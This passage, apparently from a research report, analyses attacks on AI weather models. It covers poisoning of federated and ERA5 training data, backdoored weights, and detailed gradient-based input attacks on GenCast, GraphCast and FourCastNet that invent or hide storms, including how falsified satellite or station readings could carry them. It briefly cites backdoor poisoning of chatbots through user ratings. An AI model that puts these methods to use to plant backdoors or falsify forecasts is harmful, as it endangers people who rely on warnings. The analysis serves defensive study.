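−2, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4

The honest values still average 1. The server trims two of them but keeps a false value of 3.5, which then counts for a seventh of the result instead of a ninth. The trimmed mean is 1.36, while the plain average would be 1.28, so here the defence makes the error larger.

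Trimming can also remove accurate information. If a parameter matters only in the one region with glaciers, eight clients may send 0 and the ninth 9. The plain average is 1, which keeps some of what the model learned from that region's data, but the trimmed mean discards the 9 and gives 0.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) gives a limit on the damage when the server trims as many values from each end as there are attackers:

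(trimmed mean − honest average)² ≤ ζ² × 2b(n − b) / (n − 2b)²

Here n is the number of clients, b is the number of attackers, and ζ is the greatest distance of any honest value from the honest average. With nine clients, the factor that multiplies ζ² is 0.33 for one attacker, 4 for three and 40 for four. With five attackers there is no limit, because they are the majority. Larger natural differences between regions increase ζ and so weaken the guarantee.

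Researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2020, when Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, designed attacks that got past existing defences if clients' data differed. Two more recent defences, centered clipping and Huber aggregation, can also fail when the data differ strongly and many of the clients are malicious, according to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026).

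The temperature experiment seems to fit this pattern at first. The trimmed mean kept the error below 4.7 in every cold attack, but it gave far larger errors than plain averaging in the patch attacks with one or three malicious clients. Chichifoi and colleagues conclude that the server trims away the cold attack's parameters because they are outliers, while the patch attack's parameters blend in with the natural differences between regions.

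That explanation doesn't account for the numbers. They set the trim ratio to 0.2, and a fifth of nine clients is 1.8. Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedtrimmedavg* (2025) shows that the trimmed mean built into Flower, the software framework they used, rounds this down and drops one value at each end. The paper doesn't specify whether they used the built-in version. If they did, then with five malicious clients, at least three of the malicious values for each parameter would remain among the seven that the server averages. Trimming should not have stopped that attack, yet the error was 4.35, slightly lower than with the same defence and no attack.

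The patch result is just as puzzling. With one malicious client, trimming can raise the attacker's share of the average from a ninth to at most a seventh. Under plain averaging, a share of a third raised the error only to 4.74, so it is hard to see how a seventh could raise it to 15.81. The general warning about trimmed means is better supported than these figures, which someone should try to reproduce with the published code.

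### Could someone alter ERA5 unnoticed?

ECMWF trains AIFS on its own archives, so dishonest clients are not a threat. In a white paper for the IT company Eviden, Mahendran and colleagues call poisoning such a model "quite impractical". They argue that an attacker would need a way to change the training data, that the damage would reach only models trained afterwards, and that ERA5 is so well documented that alterations "could be detected easily". They acknowledge that poisoning might matter more for continuously retrained systems.

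An attacker would probably find it hard to get the access needed to edit the ERA5 archive directly. But observations enter ERA5 every day through data assimilation, and two accidents have shown that false ones can go unnoticed for a long time.

ECMWF releases recent ERA5 data twice. A provisional version, ERA5T, appears about five days after the date it describes, and the final version replaces it two or three months later. Normally the two are the same. In 2021, wrong snow depths from Central Asia affected the provisional data from 1 September, and ECMWF corrected the problem only from 15 November. ECMWF warned users in *Final validated ERA5 product to differ from ERA5T for Sep-Dec 2021* (2021) that the corrected data would differ slightly all over the globe. According to its documentation, incorrect snow readings may also have entered ERA5 before that September, when their effects "became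 noticeable". A similar problem occurred in 2024, when unrepresentative snow depths in the Alps affected the data from July to October, according to EMD International's *ERA5 data from July to October 2024 will differ from ERA5T* (2024).

ECMWF caught both errors in time to correct the final version, so the delay between the two versions helps keep bad data out of the final one. This supports Mahendran and colleagues. However, detection took weeks or months, and nobody had tried to disguise these errors. An attacker could choose readings whose effects take longer to notice.

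Ahsbahs, Thøgersen and Sørensen (2021), in *2021 Sep-Nov Wind Speed Differences from the ERA5T-ERA5 Anomalous Snow Depth Assimilation*, examined how the false snow affected winds elsewhere in the record. They compared the two versions for EMD International, a Danish company that supplies data and software to the wind industry. Monthly average winds at a height of 100 metres differed by less than 0.1 m/s over most of the world, but in single hours the difference could exceed 10 m/s, even over the western Mediterranean, far from the bad readings. They thought the snow probably didn't cause these large differences directly, and attributed them partly to the numerical nature of assimilation, in which a slight change in the input can shift the position of a weather front. Two versions of the archive can therefore differ greatly at a place and hour where nobody has tampered with the data. Comparing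 them would show that something had changed, but wouldn't directly identify the false reading.

ECMWF lists many known gross errors in ERA5, including surface winds of about 300 m/s at isolated points and "rain bombs", which are bursts of extreme rainfall over small areas. Anyone scanning the archive for impossible values will therefore find some that no attacker put there. The scan would also miss a backdoor like BackTime's, which changes values by a fraction of a standard deviation. A better check would test whether the variables are physically consistent, because temperatures that have been edited alone will no longer fit the pressures and winds in the same state of the atmosphere. A large edit should fail this test, but a small one might pass.

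### Copies, fine-tuning and local data

ERA5's good documentation explains how ECMWF made the dataset, but it doesn't prove that a developer's files match the original. Many people work from copies. UCAR, the consortium that runs the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, keeps one, and EMD International keeps another for its customers. EMD had to replace several months of its copy after the 2021 error. Anyone who copied the data in that period and never updated it still has the false snow.

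Untampered copies can also differ, which makes a tampered one harder to spot. Some files in the common netCDF format don't show whether their data is provisional or final, so a developer who finds a mismatch may attribute it to the version. But the large number of copies helps protect the original. If someone altered old data at ECMWF, the archive would no longer match copies downloaded years before, though someone would have to compare them to notice.

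Faults in ERA5 can spread to other datasets. CERRA, the archive in the federated experiment, takes its starting and boundary conditions from ERA5. ECMWF also found errors in daily statistics calculated from ERA5 and removed the affected statistics from its download form. Programs could still fetch them automatically, although ECMWF told users not to in *Issue affecting some parameters from the ERA5 post-processed daily statistics*.

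Poisoned data can affect only future models, but those models may come into use soon. AIFS went from its first operational version to version 2 in under 15 months. ECMWF fine-tuned the new ensemble version on analyses up to 2024, so an error planted in the 2024 analyses could have reached the operational forecast in May 2026.

These analyses also weaken the argument from ERA5's documentation, since they come from the daily forecasting system, not ERA5. The four years of analyses that NOAA used to fine-tune AIGFS contain fewer than 6,000 states at six-hour intervals. If 250 poisoned examples were enough for a backdoor, as in the experiments on language models, they would make up about 4% of that set, compared with 0.4% of the longer archive that ECMWF used. The larger share would give the attacker more influence but would also be easier to notice.

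Continuous retraining would shorten the wait further and let outsiders influence training. *AI Integrity*, a 2026 paper on backdoors, describes the equivalent risk for chatbots, where users with no internal access could draw out bad answers and give them "thumbs up" ratings that the developers later use for training. The owner of a weather station could similarly send false readings, though assimilation would dilute them for any model that trains on analyses.

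The case for trusting ERA5 is weakest for users who add their own data. A wind-farm operator might fine-tune a global model on its turbines' records, or buy readings from a private network of weather stations. Few outsiders would see that data, and there may be no second copy to compare it with. Anyone who can write to the operator's database could poison the local forecast without access to ECMWF's systems.

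### Downloaded weights

An attacker who can change a model's weights, the parameters of its neural network, doesn't need to alter the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes backdoors written directly into the weights and others built into the model's architecture, for instance through a malicious activation function (the formula a network applies to each intermediate result). An attacker can also train a poisoned model separately and replace the original model's weights with the poisoned ones.

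Mahendran and colleagues rate this risk as lower in weather forecasting than in other fields, because the attacker needs some influence over the parameters. That is reasonable for a model that a centre trains itself, but not for one from elsewhere, such as the outside models ECMWF used to run or the copy of Pangu-Weather that *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) tested, because whoever supplied those models had complete control over the parameters.

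Tests on past weather could miss a backdoor in a downloaded model, and fine-tuning on clean local data might not remove it. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) examines this risk for AI agents. A digital signature or checksum would expose a swapped file, but wouldn't help if the publisher had trained the genuine model on poisoned data.

The published research contains no documented case of anyone poisoning an operational weather model's training data. Mahendran and colleagues knew of none in February 2026, and the attacks on forecasting models in the literature are simulations. A backdoor that nobody had yet triggered could still have gone unnoticed.

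## How can small changes to current observations produce a false forecast?

An attacker who can read a model's weights, but can't change them or the training data, can still search for an input that makes the model give a chosen forecast. The search uses the same kind of calculation as training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In gradient-based input tampering, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the forecast would change if each input value rose slightly. These sensitivities form the gradient, which the attacker uses to adjust the input.

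### Why calculated changes do more than random ones

Suppose a model forecasts a town's temperature by multiplying each of 10,000 readings by a weight and adding up the results. Half of the weights are 0.01 and half are −0.01. If every reading has an independent random error of 0.1 °C, most of the errors cancel, and the forecast is typically wrong by:

0.1 × √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 0.1 °C

An attacker who knows the weights can make changes of the same size but choose their signs, raising the readings with positive weights and lowering the others. Every change then pushes the forecast in the same direction:

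10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10 °C

The attacker's changes average zero and are no larger than the random errors, so neither their average nor their size gives them away.

If a forecast of this kind uses n readings, calculated changes can move it √n times as far as independent random errors of the same typical size. In the main experiment on GenCast, the map of each variable has 65,160 grid points, so the factor for one variable would be about 255. The real factor is probably smaller, because errors in a weather analysis tend to be similar at neighbouring points and so cancel less.

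When the changes to its input are small, an AI weather model behaves roughly like a weighted sum, with the gradient as the weights. Larger changes alter the gradient, so the attacker takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

Meteorologists already make similar calculations for legitimate reasons. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (Pu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) explains that ECMWF creates the members of its physics-based ensemble using singular vectors, the patterns of initial error that grow fastest. For a physics-based model, computing the gradients usually requires writing a second program, which takes a lot of time and money. Developers build AI weather models in software that computes gradients automatically, so anyone who downloads a model's weights can compute its gradients. When Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera reran an attack on GenCast in *Guided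 Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), the search took about 14 seconds per weather event.

### The attacker's objective

That attack comes from Imgrund and colleagues. GenCast reads two states of the atmosphere, 12 hours apart, and predicts the next. The attacker adds a map of changes, δ, to each of the two:

choose δᵗ and δᵗ⁻¹ to minimise A( f(Xᵗ + δᵗ, Xᵗ⁻¹ + δᵗ⁻¹, j, n) )

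subject to, for every variable: mean of δ = 0 and standard deviation of δ ≤ ε

Xᵗ and Xᵗ⁻¹ are the true input states, and f approximates GenCast's forecast for j steps later. The number n controls how close the approximation is. A is the adversarial loss, which gets smaller as the forecast approaches what the attacker wants, and ε is the perturbation budget.

One part of the loss selects a region of the forecast, and the other computes a single number from the weather there. In the paper's example, the region is a box around London, from 51° to 52° north and from 1° west to 1° east, which holds six points on a one-degree grid. The number is the negative of the lowest wind speed among those points. Minimising this number raises the lowest wind speed in the box, so the wind must be strong at all six points.

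Each step of the search may break the two constraints, so the attacker then corrects the changes to each variable:

δ ← (δ − mean of δ) × min(ε, σ) / σ

Here σ is the current standard deviation of the changes. If the changes average 0.01 and their standard deviation is twice the allowed limit, the attacker subtracts 0.01 from each change and then halves it.

The budget limits the spread of the changes over the whole globe, not the size of the change at any one place. If the attacker altered a variable at only 100 of the 65,160 grid points, each change could be about 25 times ε. The attacker can therefore use most of the budget where the model is most sensitive.

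An attacker who wants to tamper with the next observations also has to calculate the changes before anyone has measured the weather. Imgrund and colleagues suggest calculating them from GenCast's own forecast of the two input states.

### Getting a gradient through GenCast

GenCast is a diffusion model. It starts each prediction from random noise and gradually removes the noise until a weather map remains, guided throughout by the two earlier states. According to Imgrund and colleagues, this takes 40 denoising steps for every 12 hours of forecast. A two-day forecast therefore takes 4 × 40 = 160 passes through the network, each depending on the one before.

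Computing the gradient exactly would mean working backwards through all 160 passes, which would take too many computing resources. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (Whittaker and Di Luca, 2025) reports a similar problem in NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with a neural network. The memory needed for its gradients rises rapidly with the number of time steps.

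GenCast's randomness makes the search harder still. Each run starts from different noise, so a change to the input that creates a storm in one run may fail in the next. The input can alter the whole weather map while a lot of noise remains, but only details once little is left and the map is nearly finished. Earlier attacks on diffusion models used one randomly chosen noise level and removed all the noise in a single step, so their gradients varied greatly from one draw to the next.

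Imgrund and colleagues divide the range of noise levels into n intervals and draw one level from each. They start with noise at the highest of these levels and reduce it step by step to zero. They set n to 2, so each 12 hours of forecast takes two passes instead of 40, and a two-day forecast takes eight instead of 160. The attack repeats this process 50 times with fresh noise, which favours changes that work for many random draws. The size of each adjustment shrinks over the repetitions, from 2ε to about a fiftieth of ε.

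In a test on 200 targets, replacing the approximation with the single-level shortcut reduced the attack's effect to 72% of its original size for temperature, 59% for wind and 34% for rain.

### What "less than 0.1% of the measurements" means

Imgrund and colleagues added small changes across the entire grid, to every variable in both input states, each of which contains more than five million values. According to the paper's abstract, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the paper's percentages describe the size of the changes, not the share of the data they changed. They didn't alter any raw measurements, because they started from ERA5, for which ECMWF had already assimilated the observations.

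The comparison with a single satellite is a rough estimate. Imgrund and colleagues didn't pass a satellite's false readings through an assimilation system. About 100 weather satellites contribute to ECMWF's assimilation, so they assumed that an average one accounts for about 1% of the total observation error. Because they couldn't determine the influence of any particular satellite, they set a stricter limit and let the attack increase the noise by at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is usually smaller than the observation error. To convert this limit into degrees and metres per second, they made one-step forecasts with GenCast and measured how much each differed from the ERA5 state for the same time.

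Even the 0.25% probably doesn't describe the changes themselves. Independent errors add as squares, so if the background error has a standard deviation of 1, changes of size ε raise the total to √(1 + ε²). For the total to rise by 0.25%, ε has to be:

√(1.0025² − 1) = 0.071

The changes would then be about 7% as large as the background error. If that error were 1 °C, a typical change would be 0.07 °C. The paper could also be read to mean that the changes are only 0.25% as large as the error. But the larger figure fits the paper's graphs, where the percentages are labelled as an "increase in noise", and the limit of 0.07 in normalised units that Ueyama and colleagues report from the original code. In either case, the changes are much smaller than the errors already in an analysis, and an idealised statistical test that Imgrund and colleagues tried would detect at most about 3% of the attacks.

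### Forecasting storms that don't exist

Imgrund and colleagues tested whether the attack could produce false forecasts of extreme weather at 100 sites drawn at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban areas. For each site, they picked a random time in 2022 and changed the input from two days before it, with separate attacks for wind, temperature and rain. They measured the effect as the median over an ensemble of five forecasts.

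| Forecast variable | Increase in noise needed for a false extreme | Average effect at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed at 10 metres | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s |
| Temperature at 2 metres | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C |
| Rain in 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm |

The threshold for "extreme" was high. It was based on the largest departure from the normal value for the date, for each place and year in ERA5. The threshold was the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima at each place, averaged over the globe. Ueyama and colleagues, who used the same definition, give the threshold for rain as about 67 mm above normal in 12 hours. Only 219 events worldwide exceeded it in 2022.

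A single threshold for the whole planet suits some places better than others. Temperatures vary far more in Leipzig than in Ho Chi Minh City, so the same departure from normal would be much less unusual in Leipzig.

The effects at the 0.25% limit would be of little use to an attacker. A forecast that suddenly raised the wind speed by 30.7 m/s (111 km/h) or put a city 25 °C above its expected temperature would make any forecaster suspicious. It is more worrying that, on average, a third of that limit was enough to cross the threshold for wind and temperature, and less than a fifth was enough for rain.

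Much of this success comes from the new method. Imgrund and colleagues also tried two earlier attacks, AdvDM, designed for image generators, and DP-Attacker, designed for robot controllers. Neither produced extreme wind or rain within the 0.25% limit, and only DP-Attacker produced extreme temperatures. Attacks with the new method needed somewhat more noise for cities further from the equator, but they still worked within the limit. Based on these results, Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models unless forecasters can fully trust the data sources.

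### Hiding real storms and heat

An attacker could do more harm by hiding a real disaster than by inventing one, because people would not prepare for the real one. Imgrund and colleagues tried hiding three past events by changing the input two and a half days before each peaked, again allowing at most 0.25% more noise.

Cyclone Amphan brought floods to Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020. The attack removed all forecast rain from the target region. The forecast maps for the hours in between were believable, showing the storm dropping its rain over the sea and weakening before it reached land.

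For the European heat wave of 2006, the attack targeted only the eastern part of the hot area, but the heat also disappeared from the forecast for neighbouring areas. The attack also overshot, producing forecast temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, because it was optimised for the lowest possible temperature. An attacker could avoid this by choosing a plausible temperature as the target.

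Hurricane Katrina (2005) was used to test how precisely an attack could change a forecast. The attack's loss function favoured weaker wind at the original landfall near New Orleans and stronger wind at another location. The forecast storm moved towards the new location. The storm was tracked by its lowest air pressure, which the loss function didn't include, so the attack had shifted the storm as a whole and not just its winds.

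Three hand-picked events can't show how often such an attack would succeed. Ueyama and colleagues ran a broader test on all 219 extreme rain events of 2022. They allowed the attack to change only temperature and wind, and only in one of the two input states. It still reduced the forecast rain in the target regions by 95% on average, and brought it below the extreme threshold at every grid point that had been above it. The test covered only the 12 hours after the altered state, so it doesn't show how reliably someone could hide a storm two or three days away.

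### One variable, one region or one storm track

Other researchers have attacked other models, mostly allowing much larger changes to the inputs. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a method called WAAPO to try to make the 24-hour forecast from FourCastNet, NVIDIA's AI weather model, resemble the weather 120 hours ahead. With no limit on the changes, the forecast temperatures were closer to this target than to the real temperatures at 24 hours.

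Arif and colleagues then restricted the attack. One version could alter only the temperature two metres above the ground, and another could alter that temperature only in a patch over South America. The loss also penalised values above a set maximum and abrupt jumps between neighbouring points. The temperature-only attack did about as well as the unrestricted one. The patch attack changed the forecast over South America, but they acknowledge that the temperatures there still didn't resemble the target. They suspect that the model mixes information from different places and so dilutes a local change.

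They present both attacks as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet can tolerate. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and affects all 20 of the model's variables. Measured over all variables and grid points together, the patch attack was 0.105 times as large as this noise and the temperature-only attack 0.565 times. But the temperature-only attack puts all its changes into one variable, so its typical change to temperature is:

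0.565 × √20 = 2.5 times the noise, or 0.76 standard deviations

Global surface temperatures have a standard deviation of roughly 20 °C, mainly because the tropics are much warmer than the poles. If the experiment scaled its inputs in the usual way, the noise typically changed temperatures by about 15 °C, and the patch attack changed those inside its patch by about twice as much. Both changes are too large to be mistaken for measurement error.

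The evidence that FourCastNet tolerates the noise is also weaker than it seems, because it is based on the average of an ensemble, and averaging cancels much of the effect of random noise. The individual forecasts may vary much more.

Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, set out three things that a local attack has to achieve. The forecast must match the attacker's target at the chosen places and stay the same elsewhere. The altered input must be close to the original. It must also keep the original's patterns in space and time, since neighbouring places normally have similar weather. Their method separates the input into broad patterns and fine detail with a wavelet transform. In the simplest case, it replaces two neighbouring values, a and b, with:

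(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

The first number represents the pair's average and the second its difference. If the attacker changes 10 and 12 to 10.5 and 11.5, the difference shrinks but the average is still 11. FABLE changes the fine detail more than the broad patterns, so a map of the region looks much the same. Deng and colleagues report that FABLE hit its targets about as well as existing attacks and disturbed the input's natural patterns less. They tested it on CLCRN, a smaller forecasting network, using daily rain and temperature data for 1,320 locations in North America. This setup is much smaller than a global forecasting system, but it resembles a regional model that a farming or energy company might use.

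An attacker may care more about a hurricane's path than about wind or temperature. GraphCast doesn't output storm tracks, so forecasters use separate software to find them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng and Luo (2025) used TempestExtremes, which finds areas of low pressure with a warm core and links their positions into a track. Because the program's fixed rules have no gradient, Deng and Luo trained a neural network to imitate it and used the network's gradient instead.

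Cyc-Attack has three stages. It first constructs a false forecast containing the desired storm track. It then searches for input changes that make GraphCast produce a similar forecast, and finally adjusts those changes to match the track itself more closely. The tests covered ten major storms, with forecasts of nine and a half days. A track counted as a success if at least half of its positions lay within 2° (about 220 km) of the desired ones. Cyc-Attack produced 65% of the desired tracks, while an adapted general-purpose attack produced 4%. About 24% of the tracks in Cyc-Attack's altered forecasts were false alarms that matched no target.

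The results for Hurricane Zeta (2020) show how far the attack could move a storm:

| Average distance between the desired and original tracks | Desired positions reached | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 755 km | 0% | no |
| 480 km | 40% | no |
| 240 km | 40% | yes |
| 180 km | 50% | yes |

With the most distant target, the attack removed Zeta from the forecast but did not produce a storm on the desired track. Deng and Luo point out that the attacker alters only two input states and depends on GraphCast to carry the effect through 38 forecast steps. When they altered the forecast itself instead of the input, they produced 75% of the desired tracks for the same ten storms.

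The input attack allowed very large changes, up to three standard deviations for any altered value. The height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, a standard measure of the state of the atmosphere, reached about 6,460 metres in the altered inputs, compared with a maximum of about 6,030 metres in the data for 285 real cyclones. Deng and Luo call this a slight excess and expect a smaller limit to reduce it, but they don't report how well the attack would then work.

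Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, a European Geosciences Union conference abstract, attacked the operational version of GraphCast on a finer grid of 0.25°. They too could control the tracks of tropical cyclones. But in the altered forecasts, temperature and wind changed from place to place at unrealistic rates, and the forecasts looked even more blurred than AI forecasts usually do. The same happened with a version of GraphCast that other researchers had fine-tuned to show more small-scale detail. The abstract doesn't give a budget or a success rate, so readers can't compare the attack's strength with that of the other attacks.

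### Faults in the model, or sensitive weather?

A tiny change to the observations can alter a forecast for two reasons. The model may have learned a connection that doesn't exist in the atmosphere, a weakness that better training might remove. Or the atmosphere may be so unstable that the same change would alter the real weather. An accurate model has to be sensitive in that case, so a physics-based model would be vulnerable too.

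Some scientists hope to use the second possibility. Whittaker and Di Luca changed NeuralGCM's starting state to see how much hotter the 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest could have been. In *Instability-Aware Perturbations of Extreme Events in an AI Weather Foundation Model*, Liu, Huang and Lall (2026) look for sensitive places in Microsoft's Aurora model where a small push might weaken an extreme event. Ueyama and colleagues also want to reduce real rainfall, so they had good reason to check whether the GenCast attack uses real physics.

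They concluded that the false forecasts were mostly not physically plausible. In their examples from India and Mozambique, the rain vanished from the target region without increasing anywhere nearby, although the moisture would have to go somewhere. The attack also made its largest changes high in the atmosphere, while this type of rain depends mainly on the lower and middle levels. Imgrund and colleagues had found Cyclone Amphan's decline plausible, but they were judging a single storm by eye.

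Ueyama and colleagues also fed GraphCast the changes they had calculated for GenCast. The forecast rain decreased in the examples from India and Brazil, but not enough in the one from Japan, where a typhoon caused the rain. This suggests that the attack doesn't work only through quirks of GenCast. But both models come from Google and were trained on ERA5, so they may have learned some of the same false connections.

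Ueyama and colleagues then built a method that stays closer to the kinds of weather GenCast has learned. It nudges the denoising process that creates a weather state instead of changing the finished state directly. At a strong setting, it reduced the target rain by 80% and brought every extreme grid point below the threshold, with about a fifth of the original attack's unwanted effect on the rest of the world. Some of the rain moved to neighbouring areas, as one would expect in reality. So an attacker could probably make the changes more plausible and still hide most of the rain. Ueyama and colleagues didn't test the changes in a physics-based model, where physically inconsistent changes may quickly die out.

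Pu and colleagues did make that comparison, although they were studying forecast errors rather than attacks. For 12 tropical cyclones in the western North Pacific, they used the AI model FuXi to find the initial changes that would most disturb the forecast around the storm five days later:

choose x to maximise ‖M(X + x) − M(X)‖, subject to ‖x‖ ≤ 0.4 m²/s²

M is the forecast model, X is the original starting state and x is the change. The double bars stand for an average energy that combines differences in wind, temperature and pressure. The limit would allow a typical change of about 0.5 °C if all of the change were in temperature, or about 0.9 m/s if it were all in wind.

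Pu and colleagues then put the same changes into WRF, a widely used physics-based model. The disturbances grew rapidly there too, and faster than either random changes or the differences between successive forecasts. At least some of the sensitivity found with an AI model's gradient is therefore real sensitivity in the weather, which a physics-based model also shows. They tried only to change the forecast as much as possible, without choosing where the storm should go, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could steer a storm in WRF.

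They also found that weather systems far from a cyclone mattered more for its five-day forecast than conditions close to it. An attacker might therefore disturb a hurricane forecast most effectively by falsifying data from a distant part of the ocean, where nobody is watching for the storm.

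## Would such an attack work on a running forecasting service?

Nobody has published a test of such an attack on a running forecasting service. In the experiments so far, researchers ran downloaded models on archived weather and edited the finished map from which the forecast starts. A real attacker would need the model or a good substitute for it. They would also have to produce the right changes to the map by falsifying instrument readings, and repeat this for each new forecast.

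### Getting hold of the model

The attacker needs the model's parameters to compute its gradient, and ECMWF publishes the parameters of AIFS. Imgrund and colleagues accept that the attack would become much harder if centres kept future models secret. The attacker would then have to falsify some data, wait for the forecast, adjust the data and try again. This takes at least 1,000 attempts, which would last at least 500 days on a service that produces one forecast every 12 hours.

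Even that estimate is optimistic for the attacker. Each attempt requires tampering with real observations, which risks discovery. The weather also shifts between attempts, so the attacker couldn't refine the changes for one particular storm. They would need a single pattern of changes that works in any weather, and Imgrund and colleagues did not test whether such a pattern exists.

They think it would be more feasible to train an imitation of the secret model on its published forecasts. They expect this to be slow too, because the attacker can't choose the inputs. But each forecast has many steps, and every step is an example of how the model behaves. A service that published two 15-day forecasts a day in six-hour steps would provide 43,800 examples a year, if it released the full state of the atmosphere at each step.

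An attacker might not need an imitation, because changes calculated for one model can fool another. Ueyama and colleagues measured how well changes calculated for GenCast worked on GraphCast, using both the original attack and their own method on all 219 of their extreme rain events.

| Method | Model | Rain removed from the target region | Extreme grid points brought below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
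| Original attack | GenCast | 95% | 100% |
| Original attack | GraphCast | 48% | 81% |
| Ueyama and colleagues' method, strongest setting | GenCast | 85% | 100% |
| Ueyama and colleagues' method, strongest setting | GraphCast | 56% | 89% |

The original attack lost half its effect on the rain but still hid most of the extreme rainfall. Keeping a model secret would therefore weaken an attack without reliably stopping it. However, the test covered forecasts only 12 hours ahead. GenCast and GraphCast are also closely related models, so the test doesn't show how well the changes would work on AIFS, which another organisation built.

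### From instruments to a finished map

The GenCast attack could change every value on the map separately, whereas a real attacker would change readings, and data assimilation would determine how those readings affect the map. Imgrund and colleagues argue that a satellite in polar orbit passes over every grid point about twice a day, so whoever controls one can influence the whole map. They also consider their limit on the changes conservative for a single satellite.

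But that limit applies to the map, and a small change to the map may require a large change to a reading. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the analysis at one point by 0.07 °C, a typical change in the GenCast experiment if the background error is 1 °C. If assimilation settles a fifth of any disagreement in the reading's favour (K = 0.2), the reading has to be wrong by:

0.07 / 0.2 = 0.35 °C

That would disappear among ordinary measurement errors. If many other instruments observe the same place and the satellite's share is only 1%, the reading has to be wrong by:

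0.07 / 0.01 = 7 °C

An error of 7 °C would be hard to hide. The actual error depends on how many other instruments observe the same place at about the same time, so an attack would work best where there are few.

The attacker also has less control over the pattern. Satellites mostly measure radiation, and assimilation infers temperature and humidity from it. Each correction spreads to neighbouring points and other variables, so an attacker could not use one satellite to set five million values independently. This may not matter much if broad patterns are enough. When Pu and colleagues searched for the changes that would most disturb typhoon forecasts, they removed all features smaller than about 200 km from the gradient and still found changes that moved a storm by more than 1,000 km.

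Their results point to another difficulty for anyone who controls only a few fixed instruments, which is that the most sensitive area differs from storm to storm. For Typhoon Chan-hom, changes near the centre of the storm had the largest effect on its track, while for Maysak and Chanthu distant changes mattered more. The owner of a dozen weather stations would have to wait for a storm that was sensitive to changes at those locations. A polar satellite observes almost the whole globe, so its operator would not have this problem.

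Finally, the attacker has to work from a forecast of the map. Errors in that forecast would be about 1 °C, roughly 14 times as large as the attacker's 0.07 °C changes. The attack could still work if the model's sensitivities are nearly the same for the forecast map and the real one. Imgrund and colleagues don't report how much of the effect would remain.

### Keeping the attack going

Forecasting centres issue new forecasts at least every 12 hours. If an attacker hides a storm from Monday's forecast and then stops, Tuesday's forecast may show it again. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that the attack would have to last until people had made their decisions. They also say the attacker could benefit from repeated forecasts, because each analysis builds on earlier ones and false data could accumulate.

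The thermometer from the first section shows how. The true temperature stays at 10 °C, the station always reports 14 °C, and K is 0.2. In the first cycle, the analysis is 0.8 °C too warm. Suppose the next short forecast carries this whole error into the new background, which is then 10.8 °C. The station now disagrees with the background by 3.2 °C instead of 4 °C, and the analysis moves a fifth of the way towards it again:

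new error = 0.8 × old error + 0.2 × 4

| Cycle | Reading minus background (°C) | Analysis error (°C) | Analysis error with one honest neighbour (°C) | Analysis error if half of it fades between cycles (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 1.44 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 1.95 | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 2.36 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Eventually | 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 |

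The false reading looks less suspicious each cycle, because the background it is compared with has moved towards it. An attacker who spread the attack over four cycles could also make the analysis 0.8 °C too warm with a station reading only 1.4 °C too high, instead of the 4 °C needed to do it in one cycle.

In practice, neighbouring stations and the physics of the forecast model would pull the estimate back towards the true temperature. The fourth column adds an untampered station of the same quality at the same spot. The error then levels off at 2 °C, the average of the two stations' errors. The analysis ends up 2 °C below the false reading and 2 °C above the true one, and nothing in the calculation shows which station is wrong. With three untampered stations, the error would level off at 1 °C.

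The last column shows the error if half of it fades between cycles, for instance because the wind replaces the falsely warm air with air that other instruments have measured correctly. The error then never exceeds 1.33 °C. In unstable weather, the error may grow between cycles instead.

A constant error at one station is much simpler than the GenCast attack. For each new forecast, the attacker would have to calculate a new pattern that accounts for what remains of the old one. The changes would also have less time to grow as the storm approached. The shorter time might not protect GenCast, since Ueyama and colleagues removed nearly all the target rain from forecasts only 12 hours ahead.

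However, the side effects could reveal the attack. Ueyama and colleagues compared where extreme rain was forecast outside the target region with and without the attack, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. The original attack scored between 0.47 and 0.58, so it had changed the location of much of the extreme rain forecast for the rest of the world. A forecaster might notice such a large change from one run to the next. The researchers' own method scored at least 0.96.

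### Are physics-based models safer?

Mahendran and colleagues accept that harmful changes also exist for physics-based models, but argue that the "extreme cost and required time" of finding them make such attacks unfeasible. Elsewhere in the white paper, they describe the adjoint model, which can do much of the work of finding such changes, as a mainstay of physics-based forecasting.

An adjoint model calculates how sensitive one result of a forecast is to every starting value. Suppose the error in a town's temperature forecast two days from now is:

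0.5 × today's error in the town + 7 × today's error at a point upwind

A forecaster could find the numbers 0.5 and 7 by changing the starting values one at a time and rerunning the model after each change. But the state of ECMWF's model contains about a billion values, according to the *IFS Documentation* (2026), so this would take about a billion runs. The adjoint model works backwards from the town and finds all the sensitivities in a single run. AI software computes gradients in the same way.

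ECMWF uses its adjoint model to find the fastest-growing errors, or singular vectors:

choose x to maximise ‖Mx‖ / ‖x‖

Here x is the starting error, and M approximates how the forecast model changes a small error over 48 hours. The double bars again denote an error's size, measured by its energy. If only the town's temperature mattered, the fastest-growing error pattern would lie almost entirely upwind and grow by a factor of √(0.5² + 7²), or about 7.

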